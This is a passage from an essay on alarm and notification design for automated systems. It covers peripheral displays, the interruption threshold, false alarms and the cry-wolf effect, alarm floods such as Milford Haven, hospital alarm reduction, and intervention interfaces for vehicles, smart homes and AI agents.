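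Mark Nikolic and Sarter tested peripheral vision in a companion experiment, published in 2001, with instructor pilots flying a similar simulator. One group had the standard text display, another had a more conspicuous version of it, and a third had a strip along the bottom of both monitors that signalled mode changes to peripheral vision. Both new displays improved detection and sped up responses, again without harming performance on the other tasks. Different hues marked the two kinds of mode change, and pilots misidentified only one of 576. However, Sarter reports that pilots with the peripheral displays still missed a considerable number of changes. A follow-up study traced part of the problem to the background, because people detected fewer cues when these appeared among moving objects of a similar colour, as they usually would on a modern flight deck.

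These experiments are good evidence that people can take in a simple message without stopping what they are doing, but weaker evidence about rare faults. The pilots knew that detecting mode changes was part of their job, and each pilot who wore the vibrating device encountered at least a dozen of them, so their expectancy, in the terms of the SEEV model, was well above zero. The first vibration in six months might puzzle a pilot who had forgotten what it meant. A buzz on the wrist also may not belong to the periphery, because it starts abruptly and is hard to ignore. Its success may show only that touch is a good channel for brief alerts.

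Making a peripheral signal strong enough to catch attention can also make it disruptive. *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications* compares five ways of drawing attention to an aircraft on a large screen during supervisory work. Colour, even when animated, was less effective than movement, and people sometimes overlooked notifications. They missed none that used a pulsating box, concentric circles or a change in background opacity. However, the circles and the background change were intrusive and impaired the main task, so the pulsating box is the most promising compromise.

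*Peripheral Airspeed Indication for Manual Approach* (Caron, van Paassen and colleagues, 2025) applies peripheral displays to speed control during landing, when pilots have to keep switching between the view outside and their instruments. A similar display might have helped the captain of the China Airlines 747, who was staring at his airspeed indicator while the aircraft rolled.

### Slow changes and the wrong kind of calm

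All the signals in Sarter's experiments began suddenly. She notes that peripheral vision is highly effective at detecting sudden changes, such as movement or a jump in brightness. A slow drift gives it no such change to detect. The 747's control wheel turned gradually to its limit in front of the captain, who never noticed. The Dangling String would have the same limitation. If traffic grew by 1% a day, the cord would spin slightly faster each day, and nobody would remember how it had looked a month before.

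Designers can reduce this problem by marking the normal position. With a line painted beside the control wheel, a pilot wouldn't have to remember where the wheel normally sits, although she would still have to look. Software could also track the drift and vibrate a wristband once it passes a limit. The pilot would then get a sudden signal instead of a slow change, but someone would have to choose the limit, which brings the usual problems with thresholds. Relying on the edge of attention is therefore a poor way to catch the kind of slowly developing fault Norman worried about, unless something else tracks the trend.

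Yvonne Rogers, a researcher in human-computer interaction, objected to the goal of calm computing itself. In *Moving on from Weiser's Vision of Calm Computing* (2006), she argued that research had fallen far short of Weiser's world, partly because computers were poor at working out what people were doing and what they wanted. She also thought designers should stop trying to make life effortless and build technology that engages people, so that they learn, reflect and act for themselves instead of having a smart environment act for them.

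Her practical objection has lost some of its force because AI systems have become much better at interpreting what people want, but her objection to the goal remains as strong. Weiser and Brown partly answered it by accepting that some technology, such as video games, should be exciting. It would also be hard to argue that a householder's hallway lamp should be engaging. But Rogers has a stronger case where an operator may have to take over. Bainbridge's process operators lost their skill through lack of practice, and ambient information would not have restored it. A calm display may help such an operator notice that something is wrong, but she needs active practice to know what to do next.

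### Calm robots and background agents

Researchers have recently applied Weiser and Brown's ideas to machines that carry out whole tasks on their own. *Equanimity in HRI* (Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya, 2026) adapts Case's principles of calm technology to household robots. A light on the robot's head could show that it is still working out a response. The robot could project its intended path onto the floor so that people can see whether they are in its way. It could play a cheerful melody when it finishes a task and a sad tone when it needs help. A gas leak would still set off an immediate alert that nobody could override, but residents could choose whether to hear about lights left on.

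Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya say these guidelines need rigorous experimental validation. They point out that most research on robot transparency has studied people who give the robot their full attention in a laboratory. Cooking dinner while a robot crosses the kitchen is much closer to the kind of situation calm technology is meant for.

Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Calm Agent*, apply the same approach to AI agents, which are programs that use tools to carry out tasks of many steps. An agent may work for hours on something that its user wants to think about for only a few seconds at a time. Finding out how it is getting on often means opening its window and rereading the conversation. Jin and colleagues propose three ways to interact with a running task instead:

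- **Delegate:** the user describes a goal in words, or revises one.
- **Adjust:** she uses an existing control, such as a pause button, without writing a request.
- **Check:** she reads the current state and gives no instruction.

Delegating, adjusting and checking all work on one stored record of the task, which holds its goal, constraints, current state, available actions and history. Users can change the goal and constraints when they delegate, trigger one of the actions when they adjust, and read the state when they check. The agent keeps updating the record in the background, so the user can leave and return without reconstructing what happened.

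Jin and colleagues built a desktop prototype called Orvlet. Each task appears at the edge of the screen as a small pill-shaped label with its status and main control. If the user does nothing for three seconds and the task does not need her, the pill becomes partly transparent. It becomes solid again when she moves the pointer over it, and opens into a card with more controls. If the agent needs information, its question appears at the edge of the screen and stays until she reads or dismisses it, without taking over the keyboard while she is typing.

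*Calm Agent* is a position paper with a prototype, Orvlet, which Jin and colleagues did not test on users. Their scenarios also carry little risk: playing background music, showing two time zones and a countdown, looking up how many stars a code repository has, and comparing two share prices. Nobody yet knows whether people would notice a faded pill changing state while they wrote, or how much the pills would distract them.

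The design does address the ambiguity of silence. Jin and colleagues want the display to reflect what the system has observed and to show uncertainty when the agent cannot establish the current state, which should prevent a stalled task from looking like a healthy one. This does not help when the agent is confidently wrong. If it looks up the wrong company's share price and records the task as complete, the pill will fade just as it would for a correct answer. The hallway lamp had the same limitation, since its sensors were working when it left the reader in the dark.

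The display is harder to keep calm when several agents run at once. Jin and colleagues note that requests that are reasonable individually may arrive together or interrupt the user repeatedly. Grouping them reduces interruptions but can delay an urgent decision, and prioritizing one task makes the others easy to overlook. Jin and colleagues leave open how an agent should decide which questions can wait at the edge of the screen and which justify a stronger signal.

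## The case for interrupting only when it matters

Whether an agent's question can wait depends on how harmful the delay would be and how disruptive the interruption would be. This suggests that any automated system should stay silent by default and interrupt only when the expected benefit outweighs the disruption. An operator could then forget the system between interruptions, without holding a wheel or keeping a lamp in view, but she would have to rely on it to recognise what matters.

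### The interruption threshold

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, concerns interfaces in which either the person or the software can take the next step. It describes LookOut, a program that read each email as its user opened it and estimated the probability that she would want to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked her, or drafted the appointment without asking. Horvitz derived the threshold probability at which acting and doing nothing have equal expected value, and above which the software should act.

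The same comparison gives a rule for alarms. Let p be the probability that there is a problem, c the cost of an interruption, and L the loss that the operator can avoid if she hears about the problem now. Interrupting her costs c whether or not anything is wrong. Staying silent costs L if something is wrong and nothing otherwise, which averages out at pL. Interrupting is better when

pL > c, or equivalently p > c/L

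If an interruption takes 2 minutes and an undetected fault causes 600 minutes of repairs, the threshold for interrupting is a fault probability of 2/600, or 1 in 300. At that threshold, 299 of every 300 interruptions are needless, but the policy still breaks even because the 300 interruptions take 600 minutes and the one useful interruption saves 600. Operators therefore can't conclude that their alarms are badly set just because nearly all of them are needless.

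Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating hard on another task, which raises the probability needed to justify it. If an operator is doing delicate work and would lose 20 minutes to an interruption instead of 2, the threshold rises to 1 in 30. It falls when missing a problem would do more harm.

LookOut has two thresholds instead of one because it can ask before acting, and a quiet cue can add a second threshold to an alarm system in the same way. Suppose a cue at the edge of the screen takes a tenth of a minute of the operator's time but is noticed only half the time, so that it saves 300 minutes per fault on average. The cue is worth showing once the probability of a fault exceeds 1 in 3,000. A full interruption takes 1.9 minutes more and saves another 300 minutes per fault, so it becomes the better choice above about 1 in 158. An alarm system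 can therefore use both peripheral displays and interruptions, choosing between them according to the probability of a fault.

### Waiting for a better moment

An alert is worth less to someone who was about to look anyway. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013; first presented in 1999) builds this into a formula for email. The formula multiplies the rate at which a message loses value by the delay an alert would save, then subtracts the expected cost of the interruption. To calculate that cost, the software uses the user's calendar, her typing and the sound in her office to estimate the probability of each thing she might be doing, then averages the costs of interrupting them, weighted by those probabilities.

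For example, suppose a message loses value equal to a tenth of a minute of the user's time for every minute it waits, and she would otherwise check her email in 40 minutes. She is writing, and an interruption now would set her back 5 minutes. An alert now would save only 4 minutes, for a net loss of 1. If she pauses in ten minutes, an alert then would save 3 minutes and set her back perhaps 1, for a net gain of about 2.

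Grouping messages can do the same. Suppose alerting her to a message is worth 1 minute, while an alert takes 2 minutes of her time for the first message and 0.2 for each additional one. No single message justifies an alert, but four together are worth 4 minutes and take 2.6. Horvitz and colleagues warned that adding up the values can overstate the benefit, because messages that arrive in sequence may concern the same thing. Adding up the values of alarms with a common cause can overstate the benefit for the same reason.

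*A Survey of Attention Management Systems in Ubiquitous Computing Environments* (2018) covers later systems that choose when and how to notify people, and takes its definition of them from Brian Bailey and Joseph Konstan. In a 2006 experiment, Bailey and Konstan found that people made twice as many errors and took 3% to 27% longer when the same interruptions came in the middle of a task instead of between tasks. Horvitz's own timing data showed that people wanted more time to read long messages before LookOut offered help, although the extra time levelled off.

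This is good evidence for deferring alerts that can wait. It doesn't help much with a fault that will cause damage in the next two minutes, and a system that defers alerts has to distinguish urgent problems from those that can wait.

### Why most alarms can be false

The threshold rule requires a probability, and people tend to overestimate how much an accurate detector tells them. Consider a machine that has a fault in 1 of every 1,000 checks. Its detector catches 99% of faults and gives a false alarm on 1% of healthy checks. Over 100,000 checks:

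| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No fault | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are true, or about 9%. The detector is right 99% of the time, but the machine is healthy in so many of the checks that a 1% error rate produces most of the alarms. If engineers made the machine ten times as reliable and kept the same detector, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be true. Getty, Swets and colleagues noted in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995) that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often give warnings that are mostly false.

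A designer can require stronger evidence before the alarm sounds, which reduces false alarms but misses more faults. In safety-critical work, designers usually prefer the false alarms, and by the threshold rule they are often right. If a missed fault loses 600 minutes, answering an alarm with a 9% chance of being true saves 54 minutes on average and takes only 2.

### The cry-wolf effect

That calculation assumes the operator answers. People respond more slowly to alarms that are usually false, and ignore more of them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured it with 138 undergraduates who worked on a demanding task while alarms went off. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate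 to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% or so answered all or none.

Matching, or answering alarms in proportion to their reliability, is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If every alarm has the same 25% chance of being true, either all of them are worth answering or none are. At 25% reliability, someone who matches misses about 19 true alarms in every 100 alarms, or three-quarters of the true ones. At 75% reliability, they miss the same number.

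Matching also undermines the threshold rule. The operator in the table above would answer 9% of her alarms and so catch about 9 of the 99 faults the detector found. Because she answers an alarm with probability p, its expected benefit falls from pL to p²L. If every alarm breaks her concentration whether or not she answers it, the break-even probability rises from 1 in 300 to the square root of 1 in 300, or about 1 in 17. This is only a rough guide, since Bliss and colleagues didn't test reliabilities nearly that low. But it suggests that alarms set at the theoretical threshold, which assumes an operator who answers every alarm, will achieve very little with a real one.

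The designer of an alarm benefits when operators notice it, but its false alarms also make them trust every other alarm in the room less. Stanton and colleagues, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, cite an account in which each false alarm makes "another false alarm" the first explanation that comes to mind next time. They also cite a 1989 paper in which the psychologist Robert Sorkin suggested that people regularly disabled warning systems in locomotives, aircraft and process plants. A programmer who keeps getting harmless approval requests from an AI agent may likewise stop reading them.

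Letting people check an alarm against the raw readings softens the cry-wolf effect, but checking takes time from their other work.

### Alarms that show how likely trouble is

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz had already proposed a remedy in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), where they tested alarms with graded levels that distinguished probable problems from possible ones. Participants tracked a target as their main task while also judging whether a display of four numbers came from a "signal" or "no-signal" condition. A simulated monitoring system showed them how likely a signal was. The researchers found that automated monitoring could improve performance on both tasks, and that the graded display could help people divide their attention between the tasks without necessarily requiring more of it.

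Grading might help even if people go on matching, as an invented split of the 1,098 alarms shows. Suppose the detector marks 180 alarms as "likely", of which 90 are true, and the other 918 as "possible", of which 9 are true.

| | Alarms | True | Answered | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of alarm | 1,098 | 99 | 99 | about 9 |
| "Likely" | 180 | 90 | 90 | 45 |
| "Possible" | 918 | 9 | 9 | about 0 |

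The operator answers 99 alarms either way, but catches five times as many faults when the alarms are graded by confidence. The detector is the same in both cases, and the ungraded alarms omit its confidence level.

The drawback is that operators come to ignore warnings marked "possible", which worries people in aviation, where a pilot's failure to respond to even an unlikely warning may be fatal. In this example, grading almost guarantees that the nine faults in the lower group go unanswered. Most went unanswered before, so the operator loses little, but a designer should not put anything in the lower group that somebody has to act on. Faults also differ in importance as well as likelihood, so an unlikely gas leak may deserve a louder alarm than a certain paper jam.

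### Milford Haven and the alarm flood

On 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and disturbed equipment across the site. Staff shut down most of the refinery but kept one large unit running. In that unit, a valve that should have let liquid out of a vessel had closed, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into the vessel and overflowed into the flare system, which burns off waste gas. About five hours after the lightning, a pipe in the flare system failed, and some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries.

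Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) found that in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, about one every two and a half seconds. Many of the alarms were unnecessary, and the important warnings were lost among them.

A flood like this can happen even when the alarms are well chosen. Each alarm compares one reading with one limit, so a single blockage can raise the level in one vessel, the pressure in the next and the temperature in a third, and every resulting alarm is correct. The crews in the 737 MAX accidents also faced several alerts at once. The threshold rule doesn't account for floods because it treats c as fixed. In a flood, each new alarm also delays the response to all the others, when delay does the most harm.

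*Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) describes an earlier study in which researchers filmed operators handling upsets in realistic simulators and estimated that each alarm took about 49 seconds on average. If operators should be busy no more than 80% of the time, each can handle roughly one alarm a minute. At 49 seconds per alarm, the two operators at Milford Haven could have dealt with about 27 of the 275 alarms.

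### Limits on the number of alarms

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a trade association, published a guide to alarm systems in 1999. Publication 191, as engineers call it, rates alarm systems by how many alarms one operator receives in ten minutes:

| Situation | Alarms in ten minutes | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Fewer than 1 | Very likely to be acceptable |
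| Normal running | 1 to 2 | Manageable |
| Normal running | 5 to 10 | Likely to be over-demanding |
| Normal running | More than 10 | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| After a major upset | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable |
| After a major upset | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| After a major upset | More than 100 | Excessive, and operators will probably abandon the system |

EEMUA's guide *Alarm Systems* reached its fourth edition in 2024. The International Society of Automation's standard ISA-18.2 covers similar ground. Drawing on both documents, the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) limits the word "alarm" to a problem that requires the operator to act, which excludes many control-room notifications. An alarm flood begins when the rate exceeds about ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when it drops below five.

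Emerson, which makes control systems, lists typical targets based on these documents: an average of one or two alarms per ten minutes, and less than 1% of the time in flood. A plant could meet the second target and still spend 87 hours a year in flood, probably including the hours when its operators most need to think.

Many plants are far from meeting alarm targets. According to the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016), following Publication 191 may mean cutting alarms by a factor of ten. Reising and Montgomery collected data on 37 operator consoles, mostly in North American refineries and chemical plants. About a third met the target for normal running, and about another quarter were in the manageable range. The average was 2.3 alarms per ten minutes, compared with about 5 in an earlier HSE survey.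 But none of the 37 stayed below ten alarms in every ten-minute period, and 24 had at least one period with more than 100.

Even these figures are probably better than typical, because the companies tended to supply data from their better consoles. The two consoles that came closest to the upset target may have done so only because they had no serious upset.

Rate targets also don't measure whether the remaining alarms are the right ones. A manager can meet any target by deleting alarms, so the targets are most useful as a sign that something needs fixing.

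### Does suppressing alarms help?

Software can reduce an alarm flood by holding back nuisance alarms and those that repeat what another alarm has already announced. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000) reports a test of this in a full simulator at Halden, Norway, where six two-person crews of professional nuclear operators each completed 16 trials with different alarm systems. Filtering out nuisance alarms cut the number of alarms by about half, and filtering out redundant ones as well cut it by about 75% in total.

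The operators preferred the greatest reduction in alarms and did not identify anything important that the software had removed. They wanted to look up the suppressed alarms on a separate display when needed, but did not want them constantly in view as a low-priority list.

Their performance barely changed. Every crew detected and handled the disturbances under every alarm system, and the researchers found only modest effects on workload and situation awareness. They attributed this partly to the good design of all the systems, since they had deliberately not built a bad one for comparison, and partly to the operators' ability to get information elsewhere. With only six crews, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit. It shows that skilled people can lose three-quarters of their alarms without obvious harm, but not that suppression would have saved a crew in a situation like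 Milford Haven's.

### What happened when hospitals cut alarms

Hospitals provide better evidence on outcomes, because they have many patients and alarms all day. Clinicians use the term "alarm fatigue" when constant exposure to alarms makes staff less responsive. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, recorded 396,011 monitor alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. The two busier departments had an alarm every 30 seconds on average, and the rural one every two minutes.

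Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. A one-second increase in response time was associated with an extra 128 alarms an hour for high-severity alarms, but with fewer than five for low-severity ones. Staff seem to have kept their response to serious alarms fast by letting the others wait, which is roughly what a graded system is supposed to achieve. These are correlations, though, and how quickly staff silenced an alarm doesn't show how well they treated the patient.

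The strongest evidence for interrupting less comes from warnings about drug combinations. The review *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that intensive care staff override about 90% of these warnings and that 84% of the overrides appear appropriate. Out of 100 warnings, then, staff follow about 10, rightly dismiss about 76 and dismiss about 14 that they perhaps should have followed, so they may dismiss more useful warnings than they follow.

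Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*, describe a trial of whether fewer warnings would work better. Intensive care units switched at staggered times, in random order, to a system that warned doctors only about drug combinations highly relevant to intensive care. The review reports that, among 9,887 patients, doctors' use of high-risk combinations fell by 12–14%, staff appropriately monitored more of those that remained, and patients spent less time in intensive care. Removing unimportant warnings evidently made the important ones more effective, as we would expect from the cry-wolf experiments.

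The evidence for cutting bedside alarms is more mixed. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* reports a randomised trial of alarms that go off when a patient at risk of falling gets up. On wards that had used the alarms heavily, reducing their use was non-inferior to usual care, meaning that any increase in falls stayed within a limit set in advance. The result was uncertain for wards that eliminated the alarms. Patients on those wards reported fewer alarms disturbing their sleep, but not better sleep overall. The trial could not establish whether the alarms prevent falls.

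Some alarms are better adjusted than removed. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a 2026 review, describes an American study in which staff adjusted the heart-rate and breathing-rate limits by 15%. Alarms that required no action fell by 43%, with no reported loss of safety. The study was not randomised, so its evidence on safety is weaker than a randomised trial's would be. Training seems to help as well. In *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, nurses who received a reminder tool adjusted alarm limits and cancelled unnecessary alarms more often than a control group.

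Hospital alarms also disturb nearby patients, who can do nothing about them. The threshold rule is likely to omit this effect because it falls on someone other than the operator. The DECIBEL trial, listed in the ISRCTN registry, is designed to measure how much audible alarms contribute to delirium in patients and burnout in staff.

### Faults that nobody foresaw

All of this assumes the system has an estimate of p. For the unanticipated faults that worried Norman, it has no estimate to compare with c/L, so it stays silent however large the loss. The nuclear researchers raised the same concern about suppressing alarms, since designers can't anticipate every disturbance and may hide an alarm that turns out to be important.

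Software that learns what normal operation looks like can flag anything unusual without a list of faults. It would probably have flagged the control wheel creeping to its limit in the China Airlines 747. But unusual readings are much more common than faults. Weather, maintenance and a new supplier's raw material can all produce them, so the arithmetic that made 91% of alarms false would give an even higher share here. Better AI models can rule out many of the harmless explanations if the data they receive contains the evidence to do so.

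A control system's record is sometimes inaccurate. At Milford Haven, the system wrongly showed the valve as open, so an alarm that relied on that record would not have sounded. Catching the error required comparing the valve's recorded position with the liquid actually leaving the vessel.

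## The case for designing around intervention

An alarm can go off only for what its sensors and rules can detect. Schmidt and Herrmann rely on people to notice the rest. They want automation to run quietly but be easy to change for anyone who sees it going wrong or wants something different that day. That person makes the change and hands control back. She hasn't been watching, so the interface has to bring her up to date quickly.

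Schmidt and Herrmann also expect this to make automation easier to build. Developers can worry less about rare exceptions if users can deal with them as they come up. Developers can also let the automation run in situations it can only partly interpret, which makes it more useful but more dependent on someone stepping in.

### Parking a car with three hundred actions or two

An intervention temporarily diverts a running system from its predefined behaviour. Schmidt and Herrmann use the term "intervention user interface" for one that keeps people unobtrusively aware of automated processes, suggests ways to intervene, and lets them change a running process with immediate effect. Granularity of control is the number of actions a person needs to get the result they want.

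Parking a car shows how much granularity can vary. In an ordinary car, the driver checks the situation and corrects the steering, accelerator or brake every 100 to 500 milliseconds, so a 30-second manoeuvre takes 60 to 300 corrections. With parking assistance, she needs two actions, choosing a space and starting the procedure. With a fully autonomous car, she can get out and let it find a space.

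The need for feedback varies in the same way. A driver making 300 corrections has to see the kerb constantly, but one who has walked away mostly needs to know where the car is when they return. Schmidt and Herrmann therefore keep feedback minimal during regular use, make it as fine-grained as the control while the user intervenes, and reduce it again once the automation resumes.

Herrmann describes what a driver might do while an assisted car parks itself. If she sees a group of preschoolers coming, she can pause the car until they have passed. If the car is about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree, she can take the wheel or tell the car to change direction sooner this time. She could even stand in front of the tree so that the sensors register an obstacle. Ideally, the car would recognise this as an intervention and keep treating the spot as an obstacle after she moves away.

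To choose well among these, she has to know why the car is heading for the tree. Its sensors may be unable to detect the soil, its software may be misreading their data, or a camera under the car may be dirty. Herrmann argues that drivers should have this information even though they could park by hand without it.

### Six principles for the interface

Schmidt and Herrmann reworked Shneiderman's rule on informative feedback into two demands, for feedback on whether an intervention is occurring and on its impact. The parking car shows why. When the driver pauses the car for the children, she needs to know that it is waiting and has not finished or broken down. She also needs to know what her pause has done, such as leaving the car across a cycle lane. Some of this feedback is implicit, since she can see where the car has stopped, but the system has to state the effects she can't see.

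Familiar controls can make it hard to tell when an intervention has ended. Schmidt and Herrmann consider keeping the pedals in an autonomous car so that a person can press the accelerator to go faster. When she lifts her foot, she might want to slow down or to let the automation choose the speed again. The interface also has to distinguish a one-time intervention, such as taking another route to work today, from a lasting reconfiguration, such as telling the car that the workplace has moved.

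After going through the rest of Shneiderman's rules, they arrive at six principles. Each serves one side of the feedback dilemma or both:

| Principle | What designers should do | Side of the dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Expectability and predictability | Keep automated behaviour from surprising users, and help them understand how it develops | Both, since people can look away from a predictable system and can tell when it departs from its pattern |
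| Communicate options for interventions | Show what users can change, without intruding | Keeping people informed |
| Exploration of interventions | Let users try out changes safely, for example through simulations or previews | Keeping people informed, at a moment they choose |
| Easy reversal | Provide simple ways to undo the effects of the automation and of interventions | Calm, since people can afford to notice a reversible mistake later |
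| Minimize required attention | Adjust feedback without making users ask for it | Calm |
| Communicate how control is shared | Show who is responsible for what, and who is actually in control | Keeping people informed |

These principles can conflict. Thirty devices that all display their options will clutter a house, even if each does so discreetly. Varying the feedback over time eases this conflict, because a device can hide most of its options until somebody approaches or picks up the controls. It still has to show enough beforehand for people to know they can intervene.

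### Overrides that end by themselves

An operator who turns off an automated system with an ordinary switch has to remember to turn it back on. Herrmann describes a truck driver whose emergency braking system reacts to cars that cut in from a motorway entrance. The driver switches the system off to avoid unwanted braking, and nothing on the road reminds him to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the system for a preset time, after which it turns itself back on and signals that it has done so.

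Regulators agreed on such a timer in 2022, before Herrmann's chapter appeared. The European Transport Safety Council welcomed the United Nations rules, which let drivers switch off emergency braking for only 15 minutes before it re-engages (ETSC, 2022). According to the German Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, the rules apply to new vehicle types from September 2025 and to all new vehicles from September 2028. Without the timer, a driver who switched the system off in the first hour of a nine-hour day and forgot about it would drive the remaining eight hours without it. With the timer, the driver loses 15 minutes of protection, or 20 kilometres at 80 kilometres an hour.

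It is uncertain how many accidents happen because drivers forget to switch the system back on. Schmidt and Herrmann wrote that forgetful drivers regularly cause accidents, but DEKRA, a German vehicle-inspection company, notes that there are no reliable statistics on how often drivers in serious crashes at the end of traffic jams had purposely disabled the system. According to ETSC, German investigators found automatic braking switched off in new lorries involved in collisions. Drivers apparently did this regularly to follow the vehicle in front more closely, so they would not have wanted to switch it back on.

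ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) suggests that most drivers keep emergency braking switched on. Of more than 500 truck drivers surveyed, 5% said they turned it off, compared with 56% for lane-keeping assistance. But 53% found their assistance systems' frequent warnings, errors and interventions distracting or annoying, and about a third had received no briefing on how to use the systems. Drivers may have less reason to override better systems. The German ministry reports that test drives on motorways produced no false warnings or false braking, except in a few cases at construction sites.

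The timer restores a forgetful driver's protection automatically, and it makes a driver who wants to tailgate all day press the switch about 36 times in nine hours. CLEPA's *UN to strengthen and extend use of Advanced Emergency Braking System*, a news item from Europe's car-parts industry, predicts that the braking will in practice be active almost permanently, but that depends on drivers tiring of the switch. In *From Interaction to Intervention*, Herrmann and colleagues suggest making frequent deactivation harder, and requiring two people to start an intervention while letting either of them end it. The two-person rule could work in a control room but hardly in a truck cab.

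An override can also end when a particular event occurs. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations, records an earlier German proposal to let drivers switch off emergency braking only below 30 kilometres an hour and to have it come back on above that speed. This would suit a truck manoeuvring in a yard, which no longer needs the override once it speeds up, but it would not help the driver at the motorway entrance.

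When a household turns off the fall detector while the grandchildren are playing, Herrmann and colleagues want monitoring to resume once the elderly person is alone again. That fits the need better than a fixed time, but the detector stays off if the system fails to detect that the last visitor has left. A designer could add a backup timer that resumes monitoring after three hours, even if the system still registers a visitor. This might cause a false alarm when the children stay for supper, but that risk seems worth taking in a safety system, as long as the household hears that the detector is back on.

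### Between the emergency stop and the settings menu

An emergency stop also lets people override automation, but it ends the process. Restarting may be slow and awkward, so people hesitate to press the button, and instead let a doubtful process continue or find a workaround. In Herrmann's design, the system stays active in the background during an intervention, where it can record what the person does and is ready to take over again. This makes stepping in less disruptive, so people can do it on weaker evidence that something is wrong.

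Herrmann also allows for the system to end an intervention that might lead to danger. A truck could then resume emergency braking before its 15 minutes are up. But people often intervene because the system has misjudged the situation, and the same misjudgment could lead it to cancel the correction.

Reconfiguration differs from intervention in how long the change lasts. The knob on Herrmann's office coffee machine adjusts one cup and leaves the next one unchanged. If turning it changed every later cup, that would be reconfiguration. A full intervention interface would let the drinker choose between those two effects, or recall an earlier adjustment. If nearly everybody adds water, somebody should change the preset amount.

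Frequent interventions are therefore useful evidence about the automation. If truck drivers suspend the braking at every motorway entrance, an AI system could use location data to propose suspending it there automatically, with a clear warning in the cab. Herrmann wants people to make the final decision on such changes. This is sensible, because a system that quietly made repeated overrides permanent would recreate the problem of a disabled brake that nobody remembers, even though nobody had switched it off.

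### Six levels of mental effort

Herrmann ranks interventions by the mental effort they require, which he judges mainly by how much planning they involve. His levels cover both continuous control, as in a car or a house, and decisions on individual cases, such as a warehouse system's orders.

| Level | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the automation or rejects its result for now | Delays one warehouse order until a storm has passed |
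| 2 | Takes over detailed control or changes one decision | Drives by hand past a construction site |
| 3 | Temporarily changes data, thresholds or rules | Lowers a car's speed through a scenic landscape |
| 4 | Makes a change to find out what it does | Has a route planner avoid one road to see whether rush-hour transport gets faster |
| 5 | Makes a change that takes effect over a future period | Reduces the garden watering for several days |
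| 6 | Changes several connected processes and allows for side effects | Delays several energy-hungry processes in a house until the sun is back |

The driver at the construction site sees the effect of every movement. The gardener may not find out for a week that the plants needed more water, and the householder who delays the washing may not realise she has also delayed the hot water. At the higher levels, feedback on impact therefore has to include a forecast, which can be wrong.

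An example from industrial maintenance shows several levels of intervention. An AI system warns a plant operator that a pump's pressure is fluctuating and that the pump needs replacing. She suspects a false alarm, so she gets a spare pump ready and ignores the warning to see whether the old one lasts. She can also temporarily raise the warning threshold, then check earlier cases of real pump failure to see whether the system would still have caught them. Testing the system in these ways is better than ignoring a fixed share of its warnings, because she learns how far to trust the next one. However, it requires time, a spare pump and a fault that doesn't need immediate repair.

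Herrmann derived the levels from action regulation theory, a psychological account of how people set goals, plan and use feedback. He did not test them on users. The order seems plausible for planning but less so for effort in general. For example, taking the wheel at speed beside a row of traffic cones (level 2) may require far more effort than cutting the garden's water for a week (level 5).

### Other people in the house

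Herrmann requires an intervention interface to be quick to access, with controls as easy to reach as an emergency stop. Users should not have to remember the system's previous state to return to it. Everyone an intervention affects, including people who did not start it, must be able to tell when it starts and ends. Users must be able to end it quickly and undo its effects. The system should also record what people changed and, in a workplace, why.

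People in shared homes need more than a way to start an intervention, because the change can affect everyone who lives there. Herrmann, Christopher Lentzsch and Martin Degeling examined shared homes in a theoretical analysis, without testing an interface. In one of their examples, a house raises all its blinds at eight in the morning, and a teenager who wants to sleep in tells it to keep them down until two in the afternoon. If the change covers the whole house, anyone who relies on daylight to wake up loses it too. The teenager needs a way to limit the change to one room. It should also be visible to the rest of the household that somebody has changed the schedule, and they may need to negotiate.

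Undo is more complicated when an automated process has already involved other people. In another of their examples, a fall detector raises a false alarm and a care service begins its response. Herrmann and colleagues sketch four ways to stop it:

- The person enters a five-digit code within one minute, which works only once an hour.
- She opens an audio and video link to the room for half an hour, so that an employee of the service can check on her.
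- A relative or someone else in the household enters the code within five to ten minutes.
- A relative phones the service and tries to stop the response.

The hourly limit on the code presumably prevents somebody who keeps falling from cancelling every alarm. A code alone can't establish that the person who entered it is well. The video link gives the service better evidence, but it also shows a stranger the inside of the home. If false alarms become common, the household can agree with the service on a permanent change, such as starting the video link automatically and watching for ten minutes before sending anybody.

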